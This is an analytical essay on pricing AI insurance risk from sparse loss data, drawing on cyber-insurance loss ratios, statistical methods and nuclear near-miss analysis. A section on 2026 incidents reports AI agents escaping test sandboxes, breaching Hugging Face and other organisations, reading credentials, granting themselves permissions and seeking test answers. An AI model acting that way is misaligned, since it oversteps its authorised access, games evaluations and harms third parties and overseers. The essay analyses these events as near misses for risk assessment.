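The insurer still receives 20 claims a month, but they cost nearly three times as much. The old claims are a poor guide to how often each failure now happens. But a refund for a wrong answer probably costs about the same whichever version gave it, so an insurer could reasonably keep using old claims to estimate how much each type of failure costs after it has stopped using them to estimate frequency.

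### A ceiling on the number of useful claims

An insurer can allow for age by giving older claims less weight. Suppose it halves a claim's weight every six months, so that a new claim counts fully, a six-month-old claim counts as half and a one-year-old claim as a quarter. If 20 claims arrive every month, the weights of all past claims can never add up to more than about 173:

20 × 6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 173.1

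Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.

To compare this record with the usual standard of 1,082 claims, the insurer needs the effective number of claims. This is the number of equally weighted claims that would give an equally precise estimate of frequency. Statisticians calculate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. A squared weight halves every three months instead of every six, so the squared weights add up to half as much, or 86.6 at most:

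173.1² ÷ 86.6 ≈ 346

More generally, if c claims arrive each month and their weight halves every h months, then:

Effective number of claims ≤ 2ch ÷ ln 2

The insurer gets close to this ceiling within about three years.

| Time spent collecting | Claims received | Effective number | Weight under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 240 | 208 | 0.44 |
| 2 years | 480 | 306 | 0.53 |
| 3 years | 720 | 336 | 0.56 |
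| 5 years | 1,200 | 346 | 0.57 |
| 10 years | 2,400 | 346 | 0.57 |

If claims did not age, the insurer would reach 1,082 claims in four and a half years. With a half-life of six months, it would never reach that number unless it received about 63 claims a month or the half-life were about three times as long.

Discounting older losses changes some of the earlier estimates. Without it, ten specialist insurers that pooled 100 chatbot claims a year would reach 1,082 claims in about 11 years. If a claim's weight halves every six months, they could never have more than 144 effective claims, though that is still above the 68 they need to estimate frequency to within 20%. With the same discounting, the 135 complaints a year of AI-related business email compromise would level off at 195 effective complaints.

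The formula assumes that claims arrive at a steady rate. If AI use keeps growing and claims grow with it, the ceiling rises in proportion. The half-life is a guess. At 20 claims a month, the ceiling is 173 with a three-month half-life and 692 with a one-year half-life. An insurer with a short record has little evidence for choosing one and may be tempted to pick a half-life that makes its data look sufficient.

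The effective number also measures only how much chance affects the estimate. If every claim arrived a year after the loss, the ceiling would still be 346, even though the newest claim would describe a system as it was a year ago. Real systems also do not age smoothly, since a single software fix could at once make years of claims about one failure irrelevant and leave claims about another as useful as before.

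### What happened to cyber insurers

Cyber insurers have already had to learn from losses while both the technology and the attackers changed. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that most early cyber policies mainly covered data breaches, because those were the losses insurers could see. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, which many victims kept quiet about for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

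Insurers therefore learned mainly about the cost of data breaches from the early records. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which found that a breached firm spent on average $1.07 million on lawyers, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's data and demand payment, leads to different costs. The company may pay a ransom, and it loses income while its systems are down.

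Insurers did not predict the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens*, Insurance Thought Leadership's analysis of data to the end of 2021, reports that premiums for large customers commonly rose by 100% to 150% that year.

The loss ratios below for 2017 to 2021 come from the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022), published by the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*, and those for the final two years come from the rating agency AM Best.

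| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | NAIC |
| 2018 | 35.3% | NAIC |
| 2019 | 44.6% | NAIC |
| 2020 | 66.9% | NAIC |
| 2021 | 66.4% | NAIC |
| 2022 | 45% | Aon |
| 2023 | 42% | Aon |
| 2024 | 48.7% | AM Best |
| 2025 | 53.0% | AM Best |

The compilers may use different methods, but the first two agree closely where they overlap. Slides from the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) give Aon's figures for 2019 to 2021 as 45%, 67% and 67%. AM Best reported a 4.3-point rise to 53.0% in 2025, which puts the 2024 figure at 48.7%.

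Besides raising prices after the surge, insurers often cut the most they would pay on a policy to between $1 million and $3 million, according to NAIC. They also set lower limits for ransomware and examined customers' security more closely. Insurance Thought Leadership calculates that the average premium for a stand-alone cyber policy rose by 46% in 2021, although many estimates put the rise in rates at about 100%. It infers that customers were getting much less cover for their money. An insurer comparing claims from 2019 and 2022 would therefore be comparing different policies as well as different attacks.

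### Trending, back-testing and splitting the record

Actuaries use a method called trending to restate old losses at today's level, as in the earlier example of repair costs rising by 4% a year. Trending works when the past rate of change continues and the actuary has included every important change.

Neither was true of cyber insurance. Insurance Thought Leadership started from the 2016 loss ratio of 43% for stand-alone policies and adjusted it only for the rise in reported claims per policy. This gave 118% for 2019, when insurers reported 47%, and 101% for 2021, when they reported 65%.

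The calculation left out price increases, as the analysis notes, so its result was bound to be too high. But the analysis also suggests that the reported figures were too low, because insurers had probably not set aside enough for claims still in progress. It projected that policies sold at Lloyd's of London in 2019 would eventually reach a loss ratio of 129%. Some of those policies ran well into 2020, so that ratio is not directly comparable with the American figure for 2019. Still, at the end of 2019 an insurer would have had trouble telling whether 118% or 47% was closer to the truth.

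A trend can also slow as soon as an insurer starts to rely on it. The average claim on a stand-alone cyber policy grew by 66% in 2020 and 25% in 2021, according to ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. An insurer that had expected another 66% rise would have overestimated the average claim in 2021 by about a third. Aon, which compiled the figures, advised caution in applying such trends to the past or the future.

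An insurer can check a forecasting method by back-testing it, which means forecasting the latest results from earlier data alone and comparing the forecast with what happened. For example, an insurer could forecast each past year's cyber loss ratio as the average of NAIC's figures for the years before it.

| Year forecast | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 32.4% | 35.3% | 3 points |
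| 2019 | 33.9% | 44.6% | 11 points |
| 2020 | 37.4% | 66.9% | 29 points |

At the end of 2018 the method would have looked quite good. A year later the insurer might have noticed that losses were rising and fitted a straight line through the three known years. The forecast for 2020 would then have been about 50%, still 17 percentage points too low. Back-testing can rule out methods that would have failed in the past, but a method that passes every test can still fail when attackers do something new.

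The third approach is to split the record by model generation, so that claims about an old model do not affect the price for a new one. This leaves fewer claims in each group. If an insurer's 240 claims in a year are spread evenly over four versions, each version has 60. Under the square-root rule, each group then has a weight of 0.24, compared with 0.47 for all 240 claims. A new version has no claims on the day of its release, when the insurer has to decide whether to keep covering customers who switch to it.

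Bühlmann's method could help by treating each generation of AI systems as a group. If past generations have had similar claim rates, the insurer can rely mostly on their average when a new one appears. But the insurer needs data from several generations to measure how much they differ, and has to assume that the next one will not differ much more.

Model name may also be the wrong way to group claims. Zhu lists model drift among the risks of AI agents, and a drifting system can become less reliable without a new release. Zhu also argues that insurers should rate agents partly by how much authority they have. An insurer might therefore do better to first separate systems that only give answers from those that can take actions, and split by model only where it has enough claims.

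### The dispute over cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers struggled to learn from cyber losses because many losses were hidden and attackers kept adapting. Insurers also had trouble finding out which precautions worked. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten some old accounts. The lawyers insurers supplied did not always want a record of which safeguards had been in place. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a company's revenue and industry.

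Schwarcz and Wolff expect much AI risk to be even harder for insurers to model, except for visible accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which could be frequent enough. But a hacking victim may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. Insurers may also find it harder to build expertise, because AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, while most cyber losses now fall under one.

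Trout, whose employer has a commercial interest in AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers have mostly set their prices correctly in total. His main evidence is a 2017 loss ratio of only 32.4%, despite NotPetya, a worldwide cyberattack that caused about $3 billion in insured losses. He adds that from 2015 to 2017 even the worst-hit insurers of large and complex cyber risks rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and that they usually recovered within a year or two.

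The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. American insurers wrote $1.89 billion of cyber premiums that year, so a loss ratio of 32.4% implies roughly $610 million of losses from all cyber claims. Even if all of it was for NotPetya, about four-fifths of the $3 billion must have been paid by insurers abroad, covered by other kinds of policy or recorded in later years. Cyber insurers may have had a good year because they paid for little of the attack.

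Trout treats the high ratios of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the largely unforeseen COVID-19 pandemic. Remote working left many companies less secure, and the average claim grew quickly in 2020. But Insurance Thought Leadership's figures imply that reported claims per policy had already nearly tripled between 2016 and 2019, and hardly changed in 2020. The pandemic may help explain why claims became more expensive, but it can't explain the earlier rise in their frequency.

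Trout is right that the loss ratio recovered after 2021, but an insurer can achieve that by raising prices, without learning much about attackers. If it doubles its prices while losses stay the same, a loss ratio of 67% falls to about 33%. Reported claims per policy did fall by 14% in 2021, which may reflect better security, higher deductibles or both.

Exclusions also kept the ratios down, as Trout acknowledges. The reinsurer Gen Re writes that insurers deal with widespread government-backed attacks "in the contract, not in the rate", meaning they limit or exclude the loss instead of charging for it. Many reinsurance contracts also cap what the reinsurer pays at around three times its premium. A low loss ratio on such policies is some evidence that insurers priced the losses they agreed to cover, but no evidence about the losses they left out.

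Trout also concedes that accurate pricing in total is little evidence that insurers can price each customer's risk, which was Schwarcz and Wolff's main point. They argue that insurance will do little to make AI safer but accept that crude prices based on size and industry may keep insurers solvent. The cyber record supports both of their claims. Cyber insurers stayed profitable over the period as a whole but did not foresee the largest change in their losses.

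Trout has more recently called the speed at which AI changes "the warranted concern". He thinks cyber insurers have started to solve the same problem by scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Scanning can reveal a new weakness before anyone makes a claim, but it helps less if nobody yet knows which weaknesses matter.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, also take encouragement from cyber insurance, which grew from small beginnings into a thriving business, and they expect AI cover to do the same. That may well happen, but premiums can grow without insurers learning to predict losses. American cyber premiums rose by 75.3% in 2021, and NAIC attributed much of the market's growth to higher prices.

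### The latest results

The latest figures are worse for insurers than those of 2022 and 2023. The loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, exceeding 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell for an eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026. Insurers raised prices immediately after the earlier surge, but an AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that losses are now rising while price cuts are getting faster.

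A ratio of 53% is still within the 40% to 60% that Trout gives as a normal target, and AM Best considers the business profitable. But claims by third parties, such as customers whose data a company has lost, are up 30%. These claims usually take longer to settle, so the 2025 figure may rise.

Insurers' results also vary widely around the national average. In 2024 the loss ratios of the 20 largest cyber insurers ranged from 9% to 96%, according to NAIC. Claims rose by almost 40% that year while the number of policies hardly changed, but insurers paid nothing on nearly three-quarters of the claims they closed. An insurer covering AI risks that counted reported claims as losses could therefore greatly overestimate how often losses occur.

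Cyber insurers could correct their prices fairly quickly partly because ransomware claims settle faster than data-breach claims. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes insurance as a business in which the premium "lags the actual cost of claims", and that lag will vary between types of AI loss. Deepfake payment fraud is likely to resemble ransomware. Criminals will adapt, but a company usually knows how much money it has lost, so insurers should see a surge within months. A lawsuit over something an AI system wrote may last for years, and the developer may have replaced the system several times before the insurer learns what the lawsuit cost.

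## Drawing inferences about catastrophic failure from near misses and small losses

An insurer can adjust an outdated loss record, but nobody has a record of catastrophic failures of frontier models. An insurer that wanted to cover such a failure would have to learn from other evidence, such as the years that have passed without a catastrophe, the smaller losses that AI has already caused, or near misses, which are events that could have caused a serious loss but caused only a small one or none.

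### What a record with no losses shows

Years without a catastrophe put an upper limit on how often catastrophes plausibly happen. Suppose the developers of frontier models have operated for 20 developer-years between them without one (an illustrative count). If catastrophes occur independently at a steady rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in T developer-years is e^(−rT). Statisticians usually start to doubt a rate when it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time:

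e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 ÷ T

According to the rule of three, if no catastrophe has occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual rate is about three divided by the years of exposure. Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe give a limit of 0.15 per developer per year. Five developers at that rate would together have a catastrophe about every 16 months on average. Very few people think the danger is that high, so the record does little to narrow the range of rates people consider plausible.

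Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophic failure. Five developers would need 60 years, and their systems would have to stay the same throughout. If only the last two years describe present systems, the same five developers have ten developer-years of evidence, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 3 in 10.

The rule gives a limit but no best estimate. An insurer can get one using Bayesian statistics, which combine the record with a prior, the estimate the insurer held beforehand. Suppose one underwriter expects a catastrophe every ten developer-years, about as firmly as if she had watched ten developer-years and seen one. Another expects one every 1,000 developer-years, about as firmly as if he had watched 1,000 and seen one. In the simplest version of the method (a gamma prior), each adds the recorded developer-years without a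 catastrophe to the years already imagined.

| | Pessimistic underwriter | Optimistic underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the record | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After 20 clear developer-years | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,020 |
| After 300 clear developer-years | 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,300 |

After 20 years without a catastrophe, the two underwriters' estimates still differ by a factor of 34. For a policy that would pay $1 billion after a catastrophe, the pessimist's pure premium would be about $33 million and the optimist's just under $1 million. In Bühlmann's formula, K is 10 for the pessimist and 1,000 for the optimist, so she gives the 20 years a weight of 0.67 and he gives them 0.02. Even after 300 years without a catastrophe, her price would be more than four times his.

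### Extending a curve from small losses to large ones

Insurers often estimate rare large losses by fitting a curve to the losses they have and extending it. When most losses are small and a few are enormous, they need a heavy-tailed curve, which falls slowly enough to leave room for the enormous ones. A common choice is the Pareto distribution. Above some starting size, say $1 million, the share of losses that exceed x is:

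($1 million ÷ x)^α

The tail parameter, α, controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.5, one in 32 losses above $1 million also exceeds $10 million, and one in 32 of those exceeds $100 million. If α is 1, the proportion is one in ten at each step.

When α is above 1, the average loss is $1 million × α ÷ (α − 1), which rises steeply as α approaches 1.

| α | Average loss | Share of losses above $10 billion | Average payment with a $50 million limit |
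|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.7 million |
| 1.2 | $6 million | 1 in 63,000 | $3.7 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 25,000 | $4.2 million |
| 1.05 | $21 million | 1 in 16,000 | $4.6 million |
| 1 | No finite average | 1 in 10,000 | $4.9 million |

Lowering α from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the average loss, but an insurer could not detect a change that small. If an insurer estimated α at 1.2 from 100 losses above $1 million, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.44. The average loss would be $3.3 million at the top of that range, but if α is 1 or below, the curve has no finite average and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep growing as more come in. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side of the estimate would take about 2,200 losses above $1 million.

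The last column varies much less. An insurer that caps each payment at $50 million, the most that specialist AI policies currently offer, can be quite wrong about α and still set a tolerable price. Whoever bears the losses above the cap is left with the uncertainty.

Fitting a curve to small losses to predict large ones also assumes that the large losses are bigger versions of the small ones. That may be true when a large loss is many small ones added together. If a chatbot gives one customer a wrong answer about a refund that costs $8, the same fault in a widely used model could affect ten million customers, and an insurer could estimate the total by multiplying the cost by the number of customers. But a catastrophic failure might involve an AI agent that disables a power grid, and an insurer could not estimate that loss from any number of refund errors. Someone could fit a Pareto curve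 to Xu and colleagues' list of public events, but those events have almost nothing in common.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write that past damage is a good guide when the future resembles the past, or when past events are similar enough to form a data set. Everyday AI losses meet neither condition when used to predict catastrophes.

### Heinrich's triangle

A simpler way to estimate how often large events happen is to assume a fixed ratio between them and small ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, proposed such a ratio for factory accidents in 1931. For every major injury, he wrote, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The ratio became a standard part of safety training, drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportionate number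 of serious ones.

Some evidence supports a weaker version of this idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were also more likely to have a fatal one. This supports a link between small and serious accidents within one industry, where they can share causes such as poor supervision, but it doesn't support a universal ratio of 300 to 29 to 1.

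The standard counterexample is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. But slips and falls mostly have different causes from explosions, so a refinery can reduce them without reducing its risk of an explosion.

Small and serious accidents can also move in opposite directions. Risk & Insurance's *Severe Collisions Decline While Distraction and Midday Risk Rise for Commercial Fleets* (2026) reports data from Lytx, which covers 6.3 million drivers. Collision rates rose by 4% in 2025, while the risk from severe collisions fell by 3%. An insurer that assumed a fixed ratio would have expected severe collisions to rise as well. These are small changes over one year, and Lytx sells safety technology to fleets, so the figures are only modest evidence against the triangle.

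For AI, a ratio is most believable where the same fault could cause either a small or a large loss. A coding agent with too many permissions might delete a test file or a company's live database, depending on where it was working. An insurer could reasonably treat deleted test files as warnings about deleted databases, but it would have no such reason to treat refund errors as warnings about catastrophic failure.

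### How the nuclear regulator analyses near misses

For each near miss, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the method to a review committee that recommended it in 1978 and to an inquiry after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The NRC calls a near miss a precursor if the estimated chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

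Plant operators have to report certain events to the NRC. A national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst can change the NRC's computer model of the plant to match what happened. If a backup generator failed, the analyst sets it to "failed" in the model and calculates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

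When an event such as a loss of outside power has set off an emergency, the analyst calculates the chance that the event would lead to core damage. When equipment was broken but was never needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC identified a tenth through an inspection. In one of the ten, a relief valve at the South Texas plant failed to open from the control room. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, estimated that the failure added three in a million to the chance of core damage. Earlier that year, the same reactor had lost its outside power, which carried a four-in-a-million chance of core damage.

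The NRC measures risk across all plants by adding up the probabilities for a year and dividing by the number of reactor-years, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). Suppose 100 reactors ran for a year and the only events were the two at South Texas and a hypothetical, much more serious near miss.

| Near miss | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.000004 |
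| Faulty relief valve | 0.000003 |
| Invented serious event | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.001007 |

Dividing the total by 100 gives about one in 99,000 per reactor-year. If nobody had reported the serious event, the result would have been one in 14 million, or 144 times lower.

The NRC's real results are nearly as uneven. It identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In an earlier 20-year period, one of 292 precursors accounted for about 24% of the risk. That precursor was the badly degraded reactor vessel lid and other faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. An analyst who counted near misses without weighting them by risk would learn little about the total risk.

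Analysts can also discover precursors late. Of the 90 equipment faults that the NRC classed as precursors from 2009 to 2018, 23 had existed for at least ten years, and nine of those dated from the plant's construction. The NRC therefore adds the risk from such a fault to the totals for earlier years as well as for the year of discovery.

This method estimates the chance that a defect would have led to disaster, a figure that boiler inspectors lacked. The NRC can calculate it because engineers know which safeguards a reactor has and know from long experience how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The technology is also stable. The NRC identified no new ways for components to fail in the decade to 2024.

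### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment during an OpenAI hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* explains that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safety filters that normally block such behaviour.

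The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. If they had, the damage might have spread to many of the companies that download those models, which is the main reason to consider the breach a near miss for insurers.

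Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a live database containing several hundred rows. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests.

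Companies took very different lengths of time to discover and disclose these events.

| Event in 2026 | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Time from occurrence to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | Late July | 30 July | Three to four months |
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | As early as May | No date reported | Press report of 17 September | About four months |
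| Monitoring alert about OpenAI's agents | 27 June | 27 June | 26 August | 60 days |
| Main breach of Hugging Face | About 11 July | 13–14 July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | Five days, or ten to the naming of OpenAI |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) gives the May date, and The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* gives Anthropic's July dates. An insurer that checked the public record at the end of June would have found none of these events, although three of the four had already happened.

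The main breach became public quickly because the victim noticed it. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by O'Neill and Ghaffary, reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations its models hacked had noticed the breaches. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The cluster of disclosures in July therefore partly reflects when companies started searching, and developers that have not searched may have had similar breaches.

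OpenAI's delay had a different cause. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alert, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. A nuclear plant operator might have had to report such events even if nobody thought they were serious.

### Whether the incidents led to insurance claims

None of these incidents appears to have led to a publicly reported insurance claim. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times lists hacking by rogue agents among the events that have drawn attention to gaps in AI companies' insurance, but it mentions no claim over such hacking. The companies have described what the agents accessed but have not published what the incidents cost. Claims could still follow, and the Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

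Insurers might also refuse to pay. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* notes that it is unclear whether current policies cover a loss caused by an agent acting by itself. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. Such a policy would probably not cover an unreleased model that leaves a test and attacks another company. So these near misses may never enter a claims file, even if they cost the companies a lot of money.

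### Using the incidents as precursors

The case for treating these events as precursors is that several safeguards failed in ways that would matter in a much larger accident. OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment, the people who saw the warning did not stop the test, and the agents reached parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure with administrator rights. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, so the behaviour was not simply an accident of one test. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic has also told investors about models getting round network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they had not been granted.

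The case against drawing inferences about catastrophic failure from these incidents is that they are few, differ from one another, and all depended on test conditions. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test environment, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that should not have existed. O'Neill and Ghaffary report that an older Claude model continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newest one stopped. The developers had instructed the models to hack, and the usual safeguards were not in place. Anthropic says that the guardrails on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

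Anthropic's review provides an exposure count, which is rare for AI incidents. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. The incidents involved six runs, but four of those attacked the same company for the same reason, so it is safer to count incidents. With only three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. Even a precise rate would apply only to hacking tests that might have had internet access. An insurer could not use it for a company that runs Claude as a customer-service chatbot, let alone for catastrophes.

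To follow the NRC's method, an analyst would also have to estimate the chance that the Hugging Face breach would have become a catastrophe. One expert might put it at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million. The NRC could settle such a disagreement with its model of the plant, but nobody has a comparable model of a frontier developer, with tested failure rates for its monitoring, its staff and its partners' defences. Without one, analysts cannot yet use the incidents to estimate the rate of catastrophic failure.

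Near misses can rule out some very low estimates of how often AI agents escape control. Suppose an underwriter assumed that a developer's models would break into an outside organisation once in 1,000 developer-years. If breaches were independent, the chance of at least three in 20 developer-years would be less than one in 700,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported such breaches, so the underwriter should abandon that assumption, even though the tests were similar and the breaches may not have been independent.

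Three breaches in 20 developer-years is a rate of 0.15 per developer-year. If one breach in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, as the first expert estimates, we should expect a catastrophe about every 6,700 developer-years. With the second expert's estimate of one in a million, we should expect one about every 6.7 million. The incidents are evidence about how often breaches happen, but the result depends mostly on how likely a breach is to become a catastrophe.

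## Pricing a risk that has no loss history

An insurer that has never seen a catastrophic AI failure could still work out how one might happen, estimate how likely each step is and use those estimates to set a price. Zhu notes that cyber insurers relied on scenarios and estimates of their customers' exposure before they had much claims history, and expects insurers of AI agents to do the same.

### From a scenario to a premium

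The insurer starts by listing scenarios, such as one in which an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and plants a fault in software that thousands of companies download. The insurer then estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The first figure below is the illustrative rate of three breaches in 20 developer-years, and the others are invented.

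| Link | Chance |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into an outside organisation | 0.15 a year |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.2 |
| It alters widely used software | 0.05 |
| The altered software spreads before anyone withdraws it | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.00015 a year, or about 1 in 6,700 |

The next step is to estimate the cost of the failure. If it is $20 billion, the expected loss is $3 million per developer per year. An insurer that could not pay $20 billion would cap the policy, perhaps at $500 million, which reduces its expected payment to $75,000. The cap also makes the cost estimate less important, because the insurer would pay $500 million whether the failure cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

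The insurer then adds a margin for uncertainty. If each of the last three chances could be three times too high or too low, the combined figure could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The annual chance would then lie between about 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 250, and the expected annual payment between about $2,800 and $2 million. A cautious insurer might charge close to $2 million a year, even though its best estimate of the expected payment is $75,000.

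Finally, the insurer revises its estimates. It may never see the whole chain happen, but it can test some of the links. If a developer staged 50 escapes and its staff failed to stop 20 of them, the insurer's estimate for the second link would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the annual chance would double to about 1 in 3,300.

The chance that two safeguards both fail is easy to get wrong because the failures may have a common cause. A developer that is slow to stop an escaped agent may also be slow to withdraw faulty software. If one safeguard fails 20% of the time and the other 10%, both fail 2% of the time when the failures are independent. If the same half of developers accounted for all the failures of both kinds, and the failures were otherwise independent, the figure would be 4%.

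An insurer can also leave out a scenario, which always makes the total too low. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, raises this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 government report that tried to trace every sequence of events leading to a serious nuclear accident.

### What nuclear premiums implied

American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, according to Trout. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make cover available, and insurers pooled their money to provide it. They had almost no accidents to learn from, so they set premiums by judgement.

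Trout considers this a success. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review of accident data showed the insurers' figure was more accurate. The original documents support a weaker claim than Trout's.

The 1981 study is Chernick, Fairley and colleagues' *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, written for the NRC. For the main liability pool, American Nuclear Insurers, they began with the average premium of $380,000 per reactor. They subtracted 30% for expenses and assumed that 99% of the remainder was for major accidents. If a major accident would cost the pool $92.5 million on average, the premium implied this annual chance:

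$380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 ÷ $92.5 million ≈ 1 in 350

Chernick and colleagues also adjusted for interest and refunds, and repeated the calculation for insurance on the plants themselves. They settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. Two pools owned by the electricity companies gave a much wider range, from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173, because they could demand extra money from their members after an accident.

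The 1 in 400 figure is for accidents that would close a reactor permanently and leave it unusually contaminated, not for core melts. Chernick and colleagues thought the insured events were roughly comparable to such accidents. The premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then, larger American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years and had one accident of this kind. Insurers could have arrived at about 1 in 400 by simple division, so the figure is poor evidence that they can predict accidents.

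Premiums from before the accident are a better test. Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, made a similar calculation in 1973 for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant.

| Estimate | What it counts | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, from premiums in 1973 | Accidents causing $40 million to $95 million of damage off site | 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
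| Operating record to February 1981 | Accidents that permanently closed a large reactor | 1 in 416 |
| Chernick and colleagues, from premiums in 1981 | Accidents roughly comparable to those | 1 in 400 |

Wood used Denenberg's method to compare the estimates with what happened. Claims from Three Mile Island came to $25 million. The insurers' earlier premiums implied an accident of that size every 1,060 reactor-years, and the government's Reactor Safety Study implied one every 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident by then was 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the government's.

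The accident supports Wood's conclusion that the insurers were closer, but it is only one accident, and the comparison may be unfair. Chernick and colleagues suggest that the $25 million settlement may have been for a kind of loss that the Reactor Safety Study never tried to estimate. The study also gave a range for the probability of a core melt, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At the top of that range, there was about a 12% chance of at least one melt in the 517 reactor-years that all American light-water reactors had run, so the accident was surprising but does not rule out the whole range.

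In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), NRC staff used near misses to estimate how the risk of core damage had changed since 1969. They found that it had fallen substantially since the 1970s, but they did not discuss insurers or premiums, and Taylor warned that the absolute level of risk had "large uncertainties". According to NRC (1983), industry reviewers had already claimed that an earlier near-miss report, which supplied some of the data for the 1992 review, overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of 30. The reviewers' own method was biased, because they counted extra years of operation without including the near misses from those years.

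The fall in risk also complicates the case for the insurers. Taylor reports no event in the 1980s as serious as the worst ones of the 1970s. If 75 reactors had run for ten years, each with a 1 in 400 chance of a major accident per year, the chance of no major accident would have been about 15%. The insurers' figure may have been about right for the 1970s and too high for the 1980s.

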